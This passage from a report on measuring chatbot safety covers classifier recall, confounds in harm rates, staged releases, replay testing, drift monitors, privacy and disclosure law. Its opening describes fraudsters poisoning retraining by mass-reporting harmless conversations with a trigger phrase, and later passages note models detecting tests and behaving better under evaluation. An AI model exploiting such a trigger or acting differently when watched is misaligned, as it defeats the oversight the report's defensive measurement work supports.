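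Giving less weight to people whose earlier reports were wrong would mostly penalize honest users. When 4% of honest reports are right, about two thirds of honest users who file ten reports will have been wrong every time. It is safer to look for signs of coordination, such as many new accounts reporting nearly identical conversations within an hour.

False reports can distort the mix of conversations in the training set, although they can't directly add wrong labels because people label every reported conversation. For example, fraudsters could report hundreds of harmless conversations that all contain an unusual phrase. Labellers would correctly mark them harmless, and the retrained classifier might learn to treat the phrase as a sign of safety. The fraudsters could then include the phrase in requests for help with fraud. A group could also exploit appeals in a similar way, by deliberately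 getting harmless conversations flagged and then appealing.

The company can limit how many training examples come from one group of similar conversations, and its red team can try to plant such a phrase before anyone else does. When a system trains automatically on ratings, no labeller can stop false signals. Liu and colleagues reproduce a real conversation in which a user praised the chatbot's replies after a jailbreak. Whatever the user intended, a system that rewarded praised replies would have learned to give more replies like those.

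## Telling whether a change in the numbers is real

Suppose the company in the running example retrains its chatbot, and over the next month the measured rate of harmful replies falls from 0.10% to 0.08%. The retraining may have caused the fall, but so may a change in the company's users, labelling rules or LLM judge during the same month. With small samples, a fall of this size could also be chance.

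### What can move a measured rate

| What changed | How it shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard | The rate changes only for users who have it | Release it to a random group of users first |
| Users' behaviour | People reword requests, open new accounts or avoid a subject | Follow the same users over time, and search for new wordings |
| The traffic mix | The overall rate changes, but the rate within each language or product barely does | Recalculate the rate with the old mix |
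| The policy | The rate jumps on the day new rules take effect | Label the same conversations under both versions |
| The judge | Its labels change on conversations that have not changed | Keep its version fixed, and rerun it on a fixed set of control items |
| Nothing (chance) | The change is within the margin of error and soon reverses | Take larger samples or wait longer |

A change in the mix of conversations can look like a change in safety. Suppose 95% of conversations are about ordinary tasks and 5% are personal, and the chatbot gives harmful replies in 0.08% of the ordinary conversations and 0.48% of the personal ones. The overall rate is 0.10%. If personal conversations grow to 10% of traffic the next month, the overall rate rises to 0.12%, even though the rate for each kind of conversation is unchanged. Applying the new month's rates to the old mix gives 0.10% again, so the company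 can tell that the mix caused the rise.

When the labelling rules change, labellers can apply both versions to the same conversations for two weeks. If the old rules give a rate of 0.10% and the new ones 0.13%, the rule change accounts for 0.03 percentage points of any rise from earlier figures to later ones. To make a longer trend comparable, the company can relabel a sample from each earlier month, as Pinterest occasionally does.

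Control items are conversations that the judge labels repeatedly. Suppose it labels the same 2,000 ordinary conversations every week and normally flags 10 of them. If it flags 20 after an update, the judge must have changed. In live traffic, the same change in the judge would add 0.5 percentage points to the measured rate of a harm whose true rate is 0.1%. The control set also needs harmful examples to show a fall in recall.

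A company can prevent some of these surprises by pinning the judge, which means using one fixed version of the model instead of the provider's current one. Providers eventually retire old versions, so the company should run the old and new judges side by side before it switches. According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest does something similar when it updates the safety scores that guide its sampling. It calculates prevalence with both the old and new scores and checks that the estimates agree within their margins of error.

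Published results need the same caution. OpenAI notes in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that the scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from those published at launch. Someone who compares a model's scores across two system cards may therefore be comparing two versions of that model without knowing it.

### Releasing a safeguard to some users first

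A before-and-after comparison reflects everything that changed between the two measurements. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments explain some of this variation. Even so, a company that compared one week before a launch with one week after it could easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the new model.

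A staged release avoids this problem if the company chooses at random which users get the safeguard first. Both groups then experience the same news and seasons, and the same judge labels their conversations under the same rules. The company should randomize by user rather than by conversation, because someone who sees a crisis banner in one conversation may write differently in the next. The method works less well against fraudsters, who can open several accounts and use whichever one lacks the safeguard.

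Tests on small groups of users can easily miss changes in how a chatbot handles rare harms. Suppose the company tests a retrained chatbot on 1% of its users and compares them with another 1% who still have the old version. In a week, each group has about 70 harmful conversations. If the old version replies badly in 30% of them and the new one in 15%, the company has only about a 58% chance of detecting the improvement, even if reviewers find every harmful conversation. With 5% of users in each group, the company would almost certainly detect the improvement.

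The comparison group goes without a new safeguard that might protect it. This is defensible when the company doesn't know whether the safeguard helps. For example, a retrained chatbot might handle suicidal users better, or it might refuse to talk to them. It is also defensible when the company has to release the safeguard gradually anyway, since a random order delays it no longer than any other order would. In both cases, the comparison group should keep all its existing protections, and someone outside the project should be able to end the test early if one group is clearly doing worse.

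Withholding a helpline number from someone who has just written "I'm going to do it tonight" is hard to defend, because the benefit of showing it may be large and there is almost no downside. The company can instead show a banner to everyone in that position and test two wordings. It can also run a trial among people who currently get no banner. In the running example, 25,125 conversations a day score just below the threshold, and 150 of them are harmful. Showing the banner in a random half of these conversations would test a lower threshold without removing the banner from anyone who already gets it.

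### Judging a safeguard by its own classifier

If a banner appears whenever the classifier flags a conversation, then 100% of flagged conversations have a banner, however many harmful ones the classifier misses. Few people would mistake that figure for a success rate, but the same mistake is harder to notice when engineers use a classifier to retrain the chatbot and then measure the result with the same classifier.

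Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 harmful replies a day, and the classifier detects 800 of them. Engineers retrain the chatbot to avoid replies that the classifier scores highly. The harmful replies that the classifier can detect fall by 90%, to 80 a day, while the other 200 continue as before. Ignoring false alarms, flags fall by 90%, but harmful replies fall by only 72%, from 1,000 to 280. The true reduction could be smaller still if the chatbot has learned to give harmful replies in a form that the classifier doesn't detect.

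The company therefore needs a measurement that is independent of the safeguard. Pinterest, for example, measures prevalence with an LLM judge that is separate from the models that enforce policy. A chatbot company also needs some human labels, because even a separate judge can miss the same cases as the classifier.

### OpenAI's October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It measured the effect in three ways, and the results differed considerably.

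| | Live traffic | Clinicians' ratings | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | GPT-5 from 15 August | GPT-4o | GPT-5 from 15 August |
| Material | Recent conversations | 1,814 replies in difficult conversations | More than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject |
| Fall in undesired replies: psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% |
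| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 94% |

OpenAI reports the automated results as the share of replies that comply with its rules. Compliance rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and delusions, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. To compare these results with the other two columns, we have to convert them to failure rates. For psychosis, mania and delusions, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%.

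The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement that users saw. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so they cover many of the old models' weaknesses but few of the new model's. The measured improvement also depends on the test. In the blog post's results for suicide and self-harm, failures fell by 61%, but they fell by 47% and 44% on two self-harm tests in the system card, which check only for content that OpenAI's policies forbid.

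The clinicians' figures are lower, but they measure a different change. Clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model, so their ratings don't show how much of the improvement was already present in August. They also looked only at difficult conversations and agreed with each other just 71% to 77% of the time. Inconsistent ratings tend to make an improvement look smaller. If undesired replies really fell from 30% to 10%, but raters missed a tenth of them and wrongly marked a tenth of the good replies as undesired, the measured rate would fall from 34% to 18%, a drop of 47% rather than the true 67%.

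The clinicians' results are also subject to sampling error. The 39% fall comes from 677 replies. If each model wrote half of them and clinicians rejected 40% of GPT-4o's replies, the 95% confidence interval for the fall would run from about 23% to 51%.

The live estimates are closest to what users experienced, but OpenAI does not report starting rates or margins of error. For suicide and self-harm, it attributes the 65% fall to both the new model and "additional safeguards" introduced over the same period, so the figure does not isolate the effect of retraining. The estimate also relies on comparing periods, so it has the weaknesses described above.

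The results are good evidence that the October model responds better than its predecessors in all three areas, since chance or a single faulty test is unlikely to explain them all. They are weaker evidence about how much it improved, or which area improved most, because clinicians saw the largest gain on suicide and the automated tests showed the smallest gain there. The evidence for the October update itself, rather than for all the changes since GPT-4o, comes only from the live estimates and the automated tests, which both apply the taxonomies that OpenAI used to train the model. Having clinicians rate the August model's replies, without knowing which model wrote them, would have closed this gap. None of the three methods measured whether users came to less harm.

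Tests on difficult conversations and measurements of live traffic can give opposite results, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model in the difficult tests but slightly better in A/B tests with users, though the evidence for that improvement was statistically weak. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in the difficult tests but better in the A/B tests, with high statistical confidence. OpenAI notes that the difficult tests mostly consist of very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models, while the A/B tests also reflect changes in how people use the chatbot.

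The same thing happened with GPT-5.3 Instant. VentureBeat reported that the model's system card showed worse results on self-harm, yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses when it tried the model with users. OpenAI promised to investigate the discrepancy. A company in this position should not just pick the better result, because the difficult tests may reveal a danger too rare to show up in a small A/B test.

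### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Replay testing can also separate a change in the model from a change in its users. In a replay test, an unreleased model writes new replies to a random sample of recent, de-identified conversations. If the current model also answers the same messages and one fixed judge labels both sets of replies, the users, subjects and labelling rules are the same for both models.

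Williams and colleagues tested this approach on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models. Their categories of forbidden content follow OpenAI's system cards, and their categories of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools, refine those in OpenAI's December 2025 work on production evaluations. They examined 13 cases in which the live rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts predicted it in seven. Three of the six cases the difficult tests missed were ties on extremism, where no model had produced any forbidden content. Even without those ties, the comparison is a reason to be careful with tests like the ones OpenAI used in October 2025.

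Predicting the rate itself is harder. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its statistical tests in advance and fixed its final forecasts before looking at the live results, although it had improved the replay system after the model's release. Overall, replay did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Emotional reliance is a worrying example:

| Replies per 100,000 | Previous model, live | Replay forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
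|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Delusions, mania and paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The team forecast that replies encouraging emotional reliance would become slightly rarer, but they became two and a half times as common. The live rates are based on roughly 25 cases for the previous model and 225 for GPT-5.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The forecast may have been wrong because replay tests only a single reply, while reliance can grow as the user and the chatbot respond to each other. However, when the team simulated several turns, its forecasts did not improve much.

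The team also separated errors caused by the replay system from errors caused by using older conversations. To measure the first, they had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own live conversations and compared the results with its real replies. Any difference had to come from the replay system, for instance because a search tool behaved differently. To measure the second, they compared GPT-5.4's answers to its own users' messages with its answers to messages sent to the previous model. The replay system caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay system, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a replay system more easily than they can predict what users will write.

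Another advantage of replay over written tests is that it is harder for models to detect. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of transcripts from real conversations. For replayed conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

A company launching its first chatbot has no conversations of its own to replay, but it could use public ones. When the team used public conversations from WildChat, its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. The rarest harms are hard to measure even with a large replay. At five self-harm failures per 100,000 replies, 200,000 replayed conversations would contain about ten, and a count of ten is compatible with a true average anywhere from five to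 18. Detecting a halving of the failure rate would take a much larger sample.

### Noticing drift without labels

Human labels show when a classifier has become worse, but collecting them takes time. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for drift without new labels. It works with safety classifiers built on language models, which produce thousands of internal numbers on the way to each verdict. A probe, which is a small statistical model trained beforehand on labelled examples, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the verdict matches the company's policy.

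The method uses one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones, because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. The system reverses a verdict when its estimated probability of being right is below 50%. In tests with three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed.

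To detect drift, the monitor counts verdicts whose estimated probability of being right is below 95%, and separately those below 50%. It compares the counts with their normal rates using a running total. Suppose 5% of verdicts normally fall below one of these thresholds and the company wants to detect a rise to 7%. Each verdict below the threshold adds ln(7 ÷ 5), or 0.336, to the total, and each other verdict subtracts 0.021, but the total never drops below zero. At the normal rate, the total tends to fall back towards zero. At 7%, it grows by about 0.0038 per verdict on average and passes an alarm level of 5 after roughly 1,300 verdicts.

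Sandoval and Topcu simulated drift by adding harmful and borderline material from ten categories absent from the probes' training data. The added share rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new material had reached 11.5% of traffic, but it also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs on unchanged traffic. A simpler monitor, which tracks only the distribution of the classifier's scores, also detected the drift in all 100 runs. It did so slightly later, when the new material had reached 13.4% of traffic, but raised no false alarms.

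For drift detection alone, most companies should probably start with the simpler monitor. At the running example's volume, a false alarm in about one of every six runs of 19,000 items would mean about eight false alarms a day, unless the company recalibrated the alarm for longer periods. Neither monitor has been shown to detect a rare harm becoming more common. The material that set off the alarms made up more than a tenth of traffic, while a doubling of harm in the running example would change only 0.1% of traffic.

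After an alarm, people label 300 recent items, engineers update the probes, and the update has to pass a test on 300 more. If it fails, people label further batches, and after four failed attempts the company retrains the classifier itself. Of 100 simulated episodes, 79 ended with an update to the probes that passed. The test was lenient, because an update passed if recall was no more than five percentage points below its level before the drift. Recall rose in only 44 of the 79 cases, and the typical gain was 1.4 points, less than the statistical uncertainty of a single test.

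The monitor can also stop flagging harmful material, because after each successful update the new material counts as part of normal traffic. When Sandoval and Topcu simulated several waves of drift in a row, two of the five sequences ended with a wave that set off no alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labelled anything, so nobody could tell whether the wave had done damage. The evidence covers only simulated drift in short English exchanges, with one classifier. A company can use such a monitor to decide when to look more closely, but it still needs a regular random sample with human labels.

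### How large a change should raise an alert

Day-to-day estimates always move a little, so the company has to decide which movements deserve attention. Pinterest averages its estimates over seven days and alerts the person on call when the weekly change exceeds the minimum detectable effect. This is the smallest true change that a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect four times out of five. For two separate weeks, the formula in Dobi and colleagues comes to:

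smallest detectable change ≈ 0.76 × daily margin of error ÷ prevalence

In the running example, a daily sample of 100,000 conversations gives a prevalence of 0.1% with a margin of 0.02 percentage points. The smallest detectable change is 0.76 × 0.02 ÷ 0.1, or about 15% of the existing rate. With 10,000 conversations a day, the smallest detectable change is about 47%, so the company could miss a rise of a third. At Pinterest, the smallest detectable change for three policies ranges from 5.0% to 6.5%, with between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day.

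The formula assumes that each day's error is independent. In practice, a popular topic or a confusing rule can affect a whole week, which makes the true value larger than the formula gives. Dobi and colleagues therefore check the formula's result against past fluctuations. They also find that inconsistent labelling decisions and shifts in topic often move the daily figure more than sampling error does. Buying more labels will not fix either of those problems.

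An alert set at the minimum detectable effect is also less sensitive than the name suggests. If the threshold is 15% and the true change is exactly 15%, the measured change will exceed the threshold only about half the time, so the alert will miss about half of such changes. The true change would have to be nearly 20% for the alert to catch it four times out of five. The advantage of this threshold is that it produces few false alerts. A company that compares 20 kinds of harm every week would get about five a year by chance, compared with about one a week if it alerted on every change that was statistically significant at the 5% level.

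Statistical alerts are the wrong tool for the most severe harms, because a single confirmed case, such as the chatbot helping someone plan a killing, calls for an investigation whatever the weekly average is.

### Working through an alert

An alert shows only that a number has moved. The quickest checks should come first:

1. Look in the logs for missing data or a change to the chatbot, classifier, judge, rules or sampling.
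2. Run the judge again on the same sampled conversations and on the control items.
3. Have specialists read the flagged conversations that affect the estimate most, since one with a large sampling weight can move it on its own.
4. Break the rate down by language, product and chatbot version, and recalculate it with last month's traffic mix.

If someone may be in danger, the company should act on the individual cases immediately while it works through the list.

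Pinterest checks sudden rises before trusting them, because a judge's false positives inflate the measured rate of a rare harm. It relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to specialists. If the judge caused the rise, Pinterest re-estimates the judge's error rates, applies the Rogan-Gladen correction and recalculates the figures for the affected days. It also looks more closely at widely viewed items that keep reappearing among the violations. Some reveal an unclear rule and lead to a clearer policy. Others are a new kind of abuse, which the enforcement teams need to know about, or mistakes by the judge, which go into the golden dataset.

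Pinterest saves the sampled items, weights, labels and reasons from every run, along with the versions of the model, prompt and policy. It needs these records to tell whether the judge would still give earlier conversations the same labels.

Sudden falls need as much checking as sudden rises, especially because people are less inclined to question good news. If a company counts only the flags that people have confirmed, as it should for a rare harm, the judge's false positives don't inflate the estimate, but the cases it misses still lower it. If an update reduces the judge's recall from 90% to 60%, the measured rate will fall by a third even though the chatbot is as harmful as before.

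## Protecting users' privacy and letting outsiders check the numbers

To estimate how much harm a classifier misses, people have to read conversations that it didn't flag. Nearly all of these are harmless, and many are about illness, debt or a failing marriage. In the running example, reviewers who read 100,000 random unflagged conversations find about 20 missed cases. A user who asks about a rash has no reason to expect the company to read the conversation, though someone who asks for help committing fraud might.

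Random sampling can also affect a large share of users over time, even at a low rate. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of each day's 1,000,000 conversations, each conversation has a one in 1,000 chance of being read. A user who has five conversations a week has 260 a year, so there is about a 23% chance that reviewers read at least one of them.

### What each protection costs

| Method | What it protects | What it costs in measurement |
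|---|---|---|
| Consent | People who don't want anyone to read their conversations | Those who agree may differ from those who don't |
| De-identification | Names and contact details | Labellers lose details that can decide a label |
| Access limits | Conversations from curious or careless staff | Fewer labels, and fewer people who can check them |
| Short retention | Old conversations from leaks and new uses | The company can't relabel them when a rule changes |
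| Summaries by a model | The user's own words and incidental details | Labellers can't see what the model left out |
| Aggregate analysis | Individual conversations | Rare harms disappear into large groups |
| Synthetic cases | All real users | No information about how common a harm is |

De-identifying conversations can remove evidence that labellers need. Under the self-harm rule described earlier, a story counts as present risk if its narrator shares the user's name and job. If software blacks out every name, the labeller can't apply the rule. Replacing both names with the same false one lets the labeller see the match, although an unusual combination of job, town and illness may still identify someone. The company also needs a way to reach a user in danger, so a separate team should hold the key that links conversations to accounts and log each time it is used.

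Keeping conversations for only a short time does less damage if the company plans for it. The company could delete the text after a year but keep the labels, the scores and the rule used to decide each case. When a rule changes, it can label recent conversations under both versions to link the old figures to the new ones without the old text.

Summaries are riskier when a user only hints at a problem, because the summary could lose the hint. A model might reduce the earlier request for a letter "so nobody has to sort things out afterwards" to "help with a letter about household arrangements". Even OpenAI's safety summaries, which are written to record signs of risk, scored below the maximum for factual accuracy. A company can test its summaries by having some labellers judge the harmful examples in its golden dataset from the summaries, and others judge the same examples from the full text.

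Synthetic cases expose nobody, but those for Anthropic's nuclear classifier did not prepare it for ordinary conversations about the news.

### Who agrees to share

Suppose that users agree to share 20% of the harmless conversations in the running example but only 10% of the harmful ones. The shared set would have 100 harmful conversations a day out of 199,900, a prevalence of 0.05%, which is half the true figure. Collecting more shared conversations would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Comparing flag rates would barely reveal the error. The classifier would flag 0.54% of the shared conversations and 0.58% of all traffic, because most flags are false alarms in both.

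The bias can also go in the opposite direction if people who share their conversations use the chatbot for more sensitive tasks, as may be the case in WildChat. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compared WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M with a random sample of Claude.ai conversations. Coding was common in all three, but WildChat had many requests for image-generation prompts, and LMSYS had more conversations that tested the model's limits. The three datasets also come from different products, so consent explains only part of the difference.

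Estimates of recall can also be distorted if they rely on people who agree to share their conversations. If those people write more openly about their troubles, the classifier will catch a larger share of their cases than of other people's.

An opt-out reduces these errors because fewer people are missing from the sample. If users withdraw 5% of harmless conversations and 10% of harmful ones, the measured prevalence is 0.095%, close to the true 0.1%. But a user's silence is weak evidence of consent, especially if the notice is buried in a long privacy policy. A company that relies on an opt-out should tell users plainly, inside the product, that people read a small random sample of conversations.

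### Clio and the limits of aggregate analysis

Clio is Anthropic's tool for studying conversations in groups, so analysts don't have to read them individually. A model first extracts each conversation's topic and other attributes, such as its language. Clio turns the topic descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones. A model writes a title and summary for each group, and Clio arranges the groups into broader categories for analysts to explore.

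Clio protects privacy in four ways. It instructs the model to leave private details out of its notes on each conversation and out of the group summaries. Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals private information.

Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups, which is encouraging, but the test was small. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. With that minimum, 5,000 conversations could produce at most 100 groups. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 100 groups is still consistent with a leak rate of up to 3%. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio's written summaries make it hard to offer a formal guarantee such as differential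 privacy, which mathematically limits what anyone can learn about one person from the results.

Clio sorts conversations by topic accurately and cheaply. It assigned 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers. A Claude model rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5. They then compared the average rating of each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. High ratings with few flags suggested missed harm, and the researchers found that the classifiers missed many translations of sexually explicit content. The comparison also suggested false alarms where many conversations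 were flagged despite low ratings, such as those about job applications or the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

This comparison reveals kinds of mistakes but does not measure recall, because it treats the model's ratings as correct and the model may miss the same harmful conversations as the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. In the running example, only about one unflagged conversation in 5,000 is harmful. One conversation with a suicidal user, in a group of 1,000 about writing letters, would hardly change the group's average. If such conversations formed their own group, Clio might drop it for being too small.

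When Anthropic uses Clio to find people who break its rules, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. Only a small number of authorised staff can see the results and trace them to accounts. Enforcement requires identifying accounts, but estimating prevalence does not, so a company should keep the two kinds of analysis separate.

For a rare harm, people still have to read some conversations, even if an LLM judge does most of the reading. Using a judge is less intrusive than having people read the whole sample, although some users will object to a model reading their conversations too. The human reviewers could work on de-identified text in a system that doesn't let them copy it or search for a particular user.

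### What a useful disclosure contains

An outsider who can't read the conversations has to rely on what the company publishes. The table shows what the company in the running example could disclose about a classifier for users at risk of suicide.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Present risk or a plan, under version 3 of the labelling rules, with borderline examples |
| Unit | Conversations |
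| Sampling method | For 100 days, 1,000 random conversations from each day's 994,205 unflagged ones, and 100 from its 5,795 flags; users who opted out account for 4% of traffic |
| Result and interval | 20 missed cases; recall of 80%, with a 95% interval of 72% to 87% |
| Labeller error | The same labelling process caught 152 of 160 hidden test cases; an adjudicator confirmed all 20 missed cases |
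| Changes since the last report | Version 3 replaced version 2; recall in the last period was 84% under the old rules and 81% under the new ones |

A reader can redo the main calculation from these figures. Twenty missed cases in 100,000 conversations correspond to about 199 a day in all unflagged traffic, and catching 800 of 999 cases gives a recall of 80%. The last row shows that most of the apparent fall from 84% came from the new rules. Without that row, a reader might conclude that the classifier had become much worse.

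Redoing the calculation doesn't show whether the labels are right. To check the labels, an independent auditor has to work inside the company's systems. A small random sample would probably contain no missed cases, so the auditor would learn more by rechecking the 20 missed cases, rereading some high-scoring conversations that labellers marked harmless, and slipping new test cases into the labelling queue. The auditor should choose what to reread, so that the company can't leave out awkward cases, and should publish only totals.

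Companies have reasons to withhold some figures. Tamkin and colleagues mention competitive pressure not to release data about how people use a chatbot, and publishing a classifier's recall for each type of attack would help attackers choose one it often misses. Neither is a strong reason to withhold the overall recall for suicidal users, most of whom aren't trying to evade the classifier. A company can give the more sensitive figures only to the auditor.

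### Testing by the US and UK governments

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary tests of its Constitutional Classifiers by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. They tested several versions of the classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release.

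Anthropic gave the testers much more access than an ordinary user has. They could try early versions of the safeguards and compare models with no protection, partial protection and full protection. They also saw the design documents, the detailed content rules, the known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. This access let them look where weaknesses were likely, and they found several. Anthropic fixed some individually, but redesigned the safeguards after one revealed a wider problem.

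This is good evidence that outside testers can find weaknesses a company has missed. It doesn't show how strong the classifiers were afterwards, because Anthropic gives no recall, false positive rate, number of attempts or hours spent testing. The account is also Anthropic's own. If the institutes published those figures themselves, even without the details of the attacks, readers could compare one year's tests with the next.

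### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it could cover a general-purpose chatbot that nobody markets as a companion.

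An operator must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports.

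The number of referrals doesn't measure recall. If every flag in the running example led to a referral, the company would report about 2.1 million referrals a year, 292,000 of them for real cases. With a worse classifier that caught only half of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would report about 3.8 million. A reader could easily take the higher number as a sign of better protection.

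SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't define these methods or require operators to report the results. The annual report may contain only the information the law lists, so a company that wants to disclose its recall has to do so elsewhere. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that complying may require operators to analyse and keep sensitive conversations about mental health, which could conflict with their privacy obligations.

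An earlier draft of the law, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts. Those reports would still have left out the cases operators missed. The draft also required regular independent audits with public summaries, which the final law does not. The audits would have checked compliance with the bill, so it is unclear whether they would have measured recall.

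### Article 15 of the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to requiring companies to report recall. Under Article 15(1)(e), companies must report on their use of automated content moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides the templates for these reports. Companies must give separate figures for accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system and explain how they calculated them. They must also give a measure of exposure, such as the share of all views that go to illegal or rule-breaking content.

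The template includes a field for recall "for automatically removed content" but sets no method for finding the harmful content that the system left up. In the running example, a company that counted only the harmful content it already knew about could enter 0.976, while one that read a random sample would enter 0.80. A reader could learn why the figures differ only from the description of the method.

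A company could also complete the template without revealing anything about its crisis classifier, because the figures cover moderation of content that is illegal or breaks the company's terms. A message about wanting to die is usually neither illegal nor against the terms, and showing a helpline banner doesn't remove any content.

OpenAI's 2024 report gave no error rate, but its 2025 report uses the new format. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT itself as well as ChatGPT Search among the services covered, and directs readers to the completed templates for the figures.

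On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter duties this brings, which include assessing and reducing risks such as harm to minors and to users' mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

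It is not yet settled how far these duties extend to ordinary chat. The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service because it can converse and search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a system related to the search engine, so the risk assessment would have to cover it. If the Commission agrees, approved researchers could request the data needed to estimate recall, because the DSA lets them study whether a company's measures against such risks are adequate. OpenAI would then have to decide how to let them check the labels without exposing users.
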